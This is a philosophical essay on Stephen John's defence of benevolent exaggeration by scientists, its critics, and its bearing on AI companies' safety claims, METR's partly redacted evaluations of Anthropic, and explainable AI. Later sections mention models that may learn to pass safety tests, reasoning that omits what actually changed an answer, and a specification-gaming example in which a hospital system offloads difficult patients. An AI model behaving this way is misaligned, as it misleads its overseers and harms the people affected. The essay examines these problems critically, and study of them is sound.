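John's argument about honesty goes beyond letting scientists keep their emails private. It also lets them say things that aren't strictly true. In his example, which Figdor retells, a shepherd sees a single wolf attacking the sheep. Nobody will come if he truthfully cries "one wolf," so he shouts that there is a pack, and the townsfolk come. They are wrong about the number of wolves, but they correctly believe that the sheep are in danger, and they arrive in time to save them.

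John calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. The speaker says something inaccurate so that the audience forms a true belief it would otherwise lack. John thinks climate scientists are in much the same position as the shepherd. Suppose the evidence supports a sea level rise of between 30 centimetres and a metre. An honest panel would report this range, along with any doubts about the models behind it. But policymakers and the public want clear answers, and some will take the range as a sign of incompetence or a reason to wait. If the panel says "65 centimetres" instead, it claims a precision it doesn't have, but more people may come to believe that the seas will rise dangerously.

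The shepherd overstates the danger, whereas the panel overstates only how precisely it knows the danger. Whether the panel's overstatement is more innocent depends on what the listener has to decide. A voter deciding whether to support action on climate change can manage without the range, so the panel's single figure well-leads them. The same figure misleads an engineer designing a sea wall, who needs to know that the water might rise by a metre.

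Lepoutre builds on John's argument but thinks it needs a fuller account of how falsehoods can teach people. He suggests they can simplify a subject, exaggerate its important features, or make it familiar. One of his examples is the "hole" in the ozone layer, which was really an area over the Antarctic where the layer was especially thin. But an inaccurate statement can be useful without being dishonest. A lecturer who says "this is a gross simplification" before drawing a diagram isn't deceiving anyone, and Figdor points out that a news report can be less precise than a research paper without hiding any uncertainty. The panel could say "probably around two-thirds of a metre, but it could be a good deal more or less", which is short and honest. John's argument matters only when a statement like that wouldn't work, and the one that would work depends on the audience not finding out that it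 is inaccurate.

### The ban on wishful speaking

John limits what scientists may say to get results by forbidding wishful speaking, which he defines in full in *Scientific deceit* (John 2018). A scientist speaks wishfully when she makes a claim that is not well established by the relevant scientific standards, and makes it for the non-epistemic benefits (benefits other than knowledge) that will follow if people believe it, whether or not it is true. In his example, an epidemiologist lacks the evidence to call a vaccine safe but does so anyway, so that enough parents vaccinate their children to protect the community. John counts this as deceit even if she is right that an unsafe vaccine would do more good than harm.

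An assertion must meet both parts of the definition to break the rule. An epidemiologist who misjudges her evidence has made an honest mistake and keeps to the rule, as does one who announces a well-supported result because she wants fame or a grant. The rule concerns what people assert, whatever they believe. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* contrasts wishful speaking with wishful thinking, in which someone believes a claim because believing it is pleasant or useful. An aromatherapy seller who tells expectant parents, without good evidence, that her oils reduce the pain of childbirth is speaking wishfully whether or not she believes it.

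The rule also has a plausible result in a real case. Lepoutre recounts that Anthony Fauci, then a leading American health official, deliberately played down the effectiveness of masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, partly to avoid a shortage among health workers. Protecting the supply was a good aim but not an epistemic one, and people who believed the advice ended up knowing less about masks.

The shepherd's innocence is harder to explain. He has no evidence of a pack, and he presumably cares more about the sheep than about what anyone knows. John probably relies on the phrase "regardless of whether it is true" to clear him. The epidemiologist would want parents to believe that the vaccine is safe even if it weren't, whereas the shepherd wants the townsfolk to believe that the sheep are in danger and has excellent evidence that they are. On this reading, the rule applies to the belief that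 the speaker wants people to act on, not to the literal content of the sentence.

But *Scientific deceit* makes this reading hard to defend. John argues there that scientific deceit misrepresents how a claim relates to the evidence and to scientific standards, as a spuriously precise estimate does. He also holds that deceit is normally wrong, even when it has good consequences and doesn't change how many true beliefs people hold, because it abuses the audience's trust. If so, scientists have a duty not to deceive that doesn't depend on what people end up believing, which is much closer to a basic duty of honesty than the shepherd example suggests.

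### Whose purposes does the exaggeration serve?

Figdor also argues that well-leading treats people's beliefs as mere means, which is John's reason for condemning wishful speaking. The shepherd creates a false belief to produce a true one, and he wants the true one only because it will save the sheep. Figdor thinks it makes no difference that the well-leader has an epistemic goal and the wishful speaker doesn't.

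John can answer that using people's beliefs as a means is not the same as using people as a *mere* means. A chemistry teacher may tell young pupils that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. She does this for the pupils' benefit, and few of them feel used when they learn the truth. Similarly, the townsfolk might be grateful to the shepherd if they would have been horrified to find the sheep dead in the morning.

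Whether this answer works depends on why the townsfolk would ignore one wolf. If they wrongly think that one wolf can't do much harm, the shepherd corrects a serious factual error by introducing a minor one, and John's answer seems right. But if they know what a wolf can do and don't care enough about the sheep to act, they have made no factual error, and the shepherd is imposing his own view of what the sheep are worth. Climate scientists address both kinds of people at once. Some listeners think a range of estimates means that scientists don't know what will happen, while others understand the range but care more about fuel prices now than about flooding in 2100. An exaggerated estimate may help the first group understand the facts, but it manipulates the second, so Figdor's objection succeeds against exaggeration aimed at the general public.

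### Exaggeration that depends on secrecy

Moore objects that well-leading can't work if the speaker admits to it. The shepherd, for example, can't shout "a pack of wolves, by which I mean one". Moore also doubts that the practice is rare, citing the economist Dani Rodrik. Rodrik says his colleagues freely debate the effects of trade agreements among themselves but leave out the caveats in public, because they think "you should never provide ammunition to the barbarians". People who discover that experts talk this way may start to discount what they say.

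Well-leading also fails Annette Baier's expressibility test, because it depends on the audience staying ignorant. The townsfolk rely on the shepherd to report what he sees, and he relies on them to assume he does. If both sides said this aloud, the cry would no longer work.

John might reply that people can agree to a policy without knowing when somebody is applying it. Office workers accept that the fire alarm will sometimes ring for a drill, and they leave the building anyway. The townsfolk could agree in advance that a shepherd may shout whatever brings help fastest. But they would then understand "a pack of wolves" to mean "come now" rather than as a report of how many wolves there are, so the shepherd who shouts it would be honest. The reply justifies some simplifications, since a public that knew the panel always gave the middle of its range would probably still trust the panel, but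 it doesn't justify exaggerations that people would discount if they knew about them.

John concedes that concealment can backfire. But he is committed to well-leading only when it will do more good than harm, so he can treat exposure as a harm to weigh against the benefits.

To take invented numbers, suppose the townsfolk respond to 30% of honest alarms and 90% of exaggerated ones. Suppose also that if they catch the shepherd exaggerating, they ignore his next ten alarms, all of them honest.

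- One exaggeration gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 expected responses.
- Exposure costs 10 × 0.3 = 3 expected responses.
- If the chance of exposure is *p*, exaggerating pays only when 0.6 > 3*p*, so *p* must be below 20%.

The result depends on the stakes. If tonight's attack threatens ten times as many sheep as any later one, the gain is worth 6 ordinary responses, and exaggerating is worthwhile even if the shepherd is certain to be exposed. John's argument is therefore strongest in a single great emergency and weaker when the exaggeration is repeated. A shepherd who runs a 10% risk of being caught each time has only about a 35% chance of getting away with ten exaggerations. Climate scientists have published assessments for decades while opponents search them for mistakes, so their position is closer to that of the shepherd who exaggerates repeatedly.

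The objection from respect doesn't depend on this arithmetic. A villager who learns that the shepherd calculated correctly can still complain that he had no right to manage her beliefs.

Moore also objects that well-leading works only on people who already trust the speaker. The 90% in the illustration depends on the townsfolk believing what shepherds tell them. Someone who thinks shepherds invent wolves to get attention will ignore a report of a pack as readily as a report of a single wolf. John can fairly reply that he never offered well-leading as a cure for distrust. But his main examples are climate scientists facing organised suspicion, as after Climategate, and he has given no reason to prefer exaggeration to candour with a suspicious audience.

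### Experts in positions of public trust

Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, calls John an epistemic paternalist. Epistemic paternalism means managing what people are told, without their consent, to improve their beliefs. Kelsall rejects John's position and argues that experts in positions of public trust have to earn the public's reliance through sincerity, honesty and transparency, because this is what makes their positions legitimate.

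The objection holds even if nobody is misled about anything important. A government's chief medical adviser has influence an ordinary doctor lacks, and she holds it on the public's behalf. If she keeps that influence by hiding how uncertain she is, people are relying on her for reasons she has arranged, even if all her advice is good.

John's best answer is that legitimacy comes from institutions, so a scientific adviser, like the bank clerk, could be legitimate because her institution enforces proper standards. This answers the demand for sincerity well but is a poor defence of exaggeration, because an adviser who states an unsupported figure has departed from the standards that are supposed to make her legitimate. Exaggeration also undermines John's sociological premise, since a well-led listener who relies on that premise will wrongly conclude that the figure met scientific standards.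 Kelsall's objection therefore succeeds against well-leading by public authorities, even on John's view of where their authority comes from.

### Does stating uncertainty lower trust?

John's case for well-leading assumes that honest statements of uncertainty often fail. In five experiments from 2020, one of them on the BBC News website, 5,780 people read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. Gustafson and Rice likewise concluded in a 2020 review that quantified error ranges tend to have neutral or positive effects, while reports of disagreement among experts tend to have negative ones.

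An experiment on sea-level rise comes closer to John's example. Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues showed predictions to a national sample of nearly 1,200 Americans. Some read only the most likely figure, while others also read the best and worst cases. Including both cases raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by about eight percentage points. Krosnick told Stanford News (2019) that acknowledging a range of possible futures may bolster scientists' credibility, whereas John's argument depends on it reducing their credibility.

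But the same experiment contains the best evidence for John's view. Another group read the range and also learned that storms would push the water further inland and cause damage that nobody could predict. According to *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, an account by the researchers, this admission undid the benefit of giving the range. Honesty in John's sense includes admitting doubts about how uncertain one is, which is roughly what the statement about storms did. So scientists can apparently state a range safely, but may lose some of that benefit if they add that the range doesn't capture everything.

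The shepherd also needs people to act, and they may trust a message without acting on it. In 2022 John Kerr and colleagues gave British participants either a persuasive message or a balanced one that set out risks, benefits and uncertainties. Readers found the balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines as trustworthy as the persuasive one, and the balanced message about nuclear power more trustworthy. Yet the persuasive message about nuclear power led to more support for nuclear power despite being less trusted, which favours Stephen John's view. People who began with neutral or negative views consistently trusted the balanced messages more, which favours Moore's.

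These experiments measure reactions to a single message, whereas the wolf problem is about what happens afterwards. In a 2022 study by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues, 328 British adults read either a certain or an uncertain version of a government announcement about the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine, and then read information that conflicted with it. Trust in the government fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had read the certain version, and their intention to get vaccinated also fell further. These effects are real but much milder than in the illustration, where the townsfolk stop listening altogether. Participants discovered that the government had been too confident, and people who found that officials had exaggerated on purpose would probably react more strongly.

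### John's later work on deceit and advice

The examples in *Scientific deceit* are mostly about drug companies. John cites a comparison of 96 studies of the antidepressant sertraline. Its manufacturer, Pfizer, ultimately funded and controlled 55 of them, all of which reported positive results, while results from the other 41 were far more mixed. Industry papers like these often meet the standards of medical science, so a ban on unsupported claims wouldn't rule them out. John therefore extends the idea of wishful speaking to research itself, as when a scientist chooses which kind of rat to test based on the result she wants to announce. He also argues that leaving results unpublished can be wrong whatever its overall effect on knowledge, so a scientist who accepts his arguments has to disclose quite a lot.

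In his 2019 paper on wishful speaking, John turns from evidence to values. Holman (2019), in *An ethical obligation to ignore the unreliable*, summarises John's view as that the wishful speaker secretly relies on values her listener doesn't accept. The epidemiologist, for example, has decided for the parents that a high vaccination rate matters more than strong evidence of safety. In the abstract of a talk from the same year, *Epistemic risk paternalism*, John (2019) calls the general problem "epistemic risk misalignment", meaning that scientists use values their audiences don't share to decide how much evidence is enough.

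John applies the idea to COVID-19 in *Speaking (Some) Truths to Power*, an essay for the London School of Economics based on the 2019 paper. According to reports at the time, British scientists made no recommendations about lockdown in January and February 2020 because they assumed the government would never accept one. John asks what they should have done instead. He rejects the "priest", who tells politicians what to do, and the "ascetic", who overwhelms them by reporting every fact. He prefers a "Goldilocks" adviser who selects the facts that matter to the listener.

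If your bicycle needs a repair, a colleague who knows about bicycles might see three options: a cheap repair that will last six months, a more expensive one that will last three years, and a very expensive one that will also last only six months. She should tell you about the first two and let you choose. But an adviser shouldn't just please people. A school secretary should call a lazy parent whose child is ill, because the parent ought to want to know. John thinks scientists should likewise tell politicians what people choosing for the public *ought* to want to hear. On this view, the scientists were right to consider the government's values but wrong about what those values were.

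The Goldilocks adviser improves people's decisions by choosing which truths to tell them. If your colleague said the cheap repair might kill you, just to make you buy the better one, she would be acting as a priest. The shepherd does something similar to any villager who would have stayed at home had they known the truth. John could defend the shepherd by saying that a wolf attack leaves no time for advice, but that defence doesn't apply to a panel that takes years to write its report.

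John has also complicated his account of what the public expects. In a book of essays by him, Gelfert and Frisch, he argues that people switch between two images of the good scientist. One is a cautious scientist who speaks only when she is nearly certain, and the other is a scientist who gives her best guess and revises it as evidence arrives. He thinks both appeared in the 2020 dispute over masks, when some scientists wanted randomised trials before endorsing them and others thought the existing evidence was good enough to act on. If he is right, no single way of presenting uncertainty will suit everyone, because people who expect caution will find a tentative guess reckless and people who expect a best guess will find silence evasive.

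John published three further papers on related subjects in 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Stephen John*. *Framing, Filtering and Fixing* is about the ethics of risk communication. *Against Alignment* defends the value of "non-democratic science", and its title refers to the "Democratic Alignment Approach", not to artificial intelligence. *Managing Values in Science* (2026) explains this approach as the view that scientists should match the value judgements in their research to values the public has democratically endorsed. John's opposition to it doesn't contradict his earlier worry about misalignment, because an adviser can respect the values of the person she is advising without designing all her research around the majority's.

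According to Bschir and Lohse's *On elephants and octopuses*, the third paper, *Weber's Elephant*, asks when policymakers can rationally act against good scientific advice. If they sometimes can, a refusal to act doesn't show that they have misunderstood the science, and an expert who exaggerates to make them act may be overriding a reasonable decision.

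## What the argument implies for AI developers and explainable AI

John built his 2018 argument on climate science, and his critics have extended it to journalism, medicine and statistics. He has a link to AI research through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, whose staff page, *Stephen John*, lists him as a project leader on "Science of Intelligence and its Values" from 2016 to March 2020. That project was about how value assumptions can both help and harm research, not what AI developers owe the public. Applying the 2018 argument to developers, or to the explanations that AI systems give, therefore means inferring from what John says about climate scientists.

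### Safety claims by developers

A listener who defers to a company's claim that its new model is safe relies on both of John's premises, that the claim met proper standards and that claims meeting those standards deserve belief. Both premises are weaker for an AI company than for the IPCC.

The company built the model, largely chose the tests, and earns money from the release, so there is always a commercial explanation for what it says about the model. Its claims can still be true, just as drug companies with similar incentives still run good trials. But regulators tell drug companies what a trial has to show, which gives patients some reason to think that the label is based on the evidence rather than the sales forecast.

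The standards are the other difficulty. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is still "nascent". She works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity. She explains that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks that most company claims about the risk of losing control are too imprecise to verify or disprove. If she is right, a listener learns little from hearing that a claim met the company's standards.

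METR's May 2026 review of the automated research part of Anthropic's February risk report illustrates the problem. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. The conclusion may still have been true, but by John's criterion Anthropic was in the position of the scientist who announces a result she finds convincing before anyone has reviewed it.

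### Why the argument does not license secrecy

A developer might cite John to defend keeping its safety research private, on the grounds that the public would misread the messy details and withdraw trust that the company deserves. This defence assumes that the company deserves trust. Because John takes the climate scientists to have been reliable, he can say that Climategate did harm. Listeners are still trying to find out whether AI companies are reliable about safety, and secrecy removes the evidence that would help them. John's later work on drug companies, where he argues that leaving results unpublished can be wrong, is a closer guide to the AI industry than his work on the IPCC.

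Developers usually give a different reason for secrecy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some of its safety information could be useful to malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Both concerns assume that readers would understand the information and use it, whereas John worries that they would misunderstand it. Withholding dangerous details may well be justified, but the justification doesn't depend on the public's false picture of science.

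A company could stay silent, but John's ban on wishful speaking would still apply to anything it said. It could not call a model safe on inadequate evidence to help sales. A developer that followed the rule would more often say something like "we tested for these behaviours for six weeks and did not find them". The rule would also forbid a company to exaggerate how powerful its model is in order to impress investors.

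### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Applying these ideas can be hard for outsiders, as a recent case shows. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

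METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and added that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

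Most of the evidence behind these conclusions is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are also missing.

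An outside reader should therefore trust some of the report's claims more than others. Every published estimate is above 1, which is decent public evidence that the benchmark scores are rising faster than before. The evidence that the pace has doubled is weaker. For the 80% figure, the reader has little more than METR's word.

John sees nothing wrong with taking somebody's word. Hardly anyone who defers to the IPCC has read the studies it cites, but other climate scientists can read them and would complain if the panel had misused them. Anthropic's redactions keep the evidence from experts as well as the public, which removes one of the main reasons to think an error would come to light.

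### A factor of two

METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

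The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The public sentence matched the company's central estimate but left out its doubts, so it fell short of honesty in John's sense. How much this matters depends on the reader, as it did with the single figure for sea-level rise. Someone who only wanted to know whether AI was speeding up AI research got a true belief, but a legislator who wanted to know whether the company was near its own threshold needed to hear the doubts. John can object to the omission on her behalf without treating honesty as a basic duty, because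 it left her with a worse belief about something she had to decide. We can't tell from the wording alone whether the sentence was also wishful speaking, because that depends on why Anthropic chose it.

### The public and the evaluators

METR is acting here as what Moore calls a trust proxy, since it examines the company on behalf of people who can't. It had some of the features a proxy needs, because it controlled its own methods and conclusions and could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Its terms for an earlier review were worse, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, although it redacted nothing.

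Not everyone accepts METR as a proxy. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the assessment team declined a job offer from Anthropic. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

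These are real weaknesses, but METR has twice published conclusions less favourable than the company's own, which a captured evaluator would have had reason to avoid. The dependence on Anthropic's permission is the more serious problem. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and a proxy that can lose access by displeasing the company is weak, however honest its staff are.

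In November 2026, the chair of a House of Commons committee, another proxy, wrote to Anthropic asking to see the redacted material. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December and declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. A Commons committee was one of the bodies that investigated the Climategate emails. In this case, the company under examination decides which proxies can see the evidence.

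Cotra would rely less on proxies. She thinks outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions as little as possible. Publishing the evidence would also show which evaluators are competent. John's sausage-factory argument doesn't count against this, because the readers she has in mind are scientists, who already know how research works in practice. His own model gives her some support, because in his model people can defer to an accredited type of expert only where somebody has worked out what the accreditation should require, and nobody has yet done that for AI evaluators.

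California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, treats the two audiences very differently. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The Act gives outside evaluators no right of access, and METR's access to Anthropic was voluntary. Developers don't have to use outside evaluators, only to disclose how far they were involved.

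If John is right that raw evidence can mislead people who don't know how research works, this arrangement is backwards. The readers best able to use the evidence have no legal right to it, while the public gets summaries it can't check. The Act does come close to banning wishful speaking. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban is easier to enforce than John's rule because a prosecutor doesn't have to show what the speaker hoped to gain.

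### Koskinen and Peters on opaque systems

Developers can withhold evidence, but some facts about AI systems are hidden from the developers too. Explainable AI methods try to help by producing human-readable reasons for a system's outputs. For example, a second program might highlight the parts of a brain scan that most affected how an AI system classified it.

Inkeri Koskinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, thinks opaque systems cause a special problem for science. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) starts from the fact that scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check. A climate modeller, for example, may be unable to judge the chemistry behind an ice-core record. Koskinen and many other philosophers think this dependence is acceptable only if scientists can trust one another. They distinguish trust from mere reliance.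 A climber relies on her rope and may be disappointed if it breaks, but only a person can betray her, because only people can take responsibility for what they do.

Scientists rely on instruments too. On the usual view, as Koskinen reconstructs it, this is fine as long as somebody trustworthy understands how the instrument works and takes responsibility for it. Scientists are then still trusting a person, even when a machine does the measuring. Many AI systems don't meet this condition because their processing is too fast and complex for anyone to understand. The system can't take responsibility because it isn't the right kind of agent, and its users can't take informed responsibility for a process they don't understand. Koskinen's argument applies even if the systems are accurate.

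Uwe Peters, a philosopher at Utrecht University, replies in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that human minds are opaque as well. Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. When asked to justify the diagnosis, she points to plaques in a particular region, describes her training, and cites her record of accurate diagnoses. She can't be sure that nothing else influenced her, yet her colleagues are right to trust her. Peters argues that explainable AI can supply the same kinds of reasons. Developers can also test an explanation, for instance by hiding the part of the image it highlights and checking whether the system performs worse.

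Peters thinks that, besides making their models accurate, developers must have experts validate them, work with scientists on the design, monitor performance, and provide explanations that are sufficiently faithful to what the model does. He admits that current methods may be far from meeting these conditions. He also suggests that trust comes in degrees, so AI-based research might deserve somewhat less of it than research done by people alone.

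John's comparison with human minds defeats any demand for complete transparency, since no scientist could meet it. It is less successful against the more modest demand to know what kinds of mistakes a system is likely to make. The neuroradiologist's colleagues have the same kind of brain and similar training, so they have a fair idea of the mistakes she is likely to make. They know much less about a neural network's likely mistakes, and a good record on past scans is weaker evidence when the next scan comes from a different machine or a different group of patients.

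### What John's model adds

On John's model, both philosophers may be giving explanations too much weight. Two of the neuroradiologist's three reasons, her training and her record, would support the diagnosis even if she couldn't explain it. If the creationist teacher can pass John's test without believing what she says, a machine with no beliefs could presumably pass it too. John takes the idea of norm-based trust from Philip Nickel, whose account of trust Koskinen cites as one that extends to machines.

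But the model alone can't settle Koskinen's question, which is whether scientists who use opaque systems can apply their standards properly, because it's built on the assumption that they have. If they can't, the sociological premise is false of their research, and the public shouldn't defer to that research. A patient can reasonably accept an AI diagnosis that nobody can explain, but only if somebody has tested the system on patients like her and will withdraw it if it starts to fail.

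Explanations may also mislead people, much as the Climategate emails did. If someone assumes that an AI system analyzes scans the way a doctor does, she may trust a wrong diagnosis because the system highlighted a sensible-looking area, or reject a correct one because it relied on a pattern that no doctor would look for. In both cases, her false assumption about how the system works causes the mistake, even if the explanation is accurate.

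Experiments provide little evidence that explanations help. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference. In experiments from 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. One would expect this if people treat an explanation as a sign of competence and don't use it to check the answer.

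Explanations can also be false. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so readers could not take detail as a sign that the reasoning was complete. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates will differ for newer ones. But on John's account, any explanation is a further claim that needs its own evidence that it met good standards.

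Peters points out that an inaccurate explanation can still be useful, as when physicists use frictionless planes. This is close to John's idea of well-leading, and the same limit applies. Physicists tell their students that the planes are imaginary, and developers would have to be as open about their simplified explanations.

The public might want to know things about an AI system that nobody is in a position to disclose. Rune Nyrup, a philosopher who also worked at the Leverhulme Centre, argues in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* (2022) that disclosing value judgements after the fact works well only for judgements about how to formulate the problem, such as a hospital's decision to train a system to reduce waiting times. It works badly for specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. The hospital's system might cut waiting times by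 sending the most difficult patients elsewhere. Nobody at the hospital chose to sacrifice those patients, so a full and sincere account of everyone's decisions would not mention that the system was doing so. The hospital would have to find out by checking what happened to the patients.
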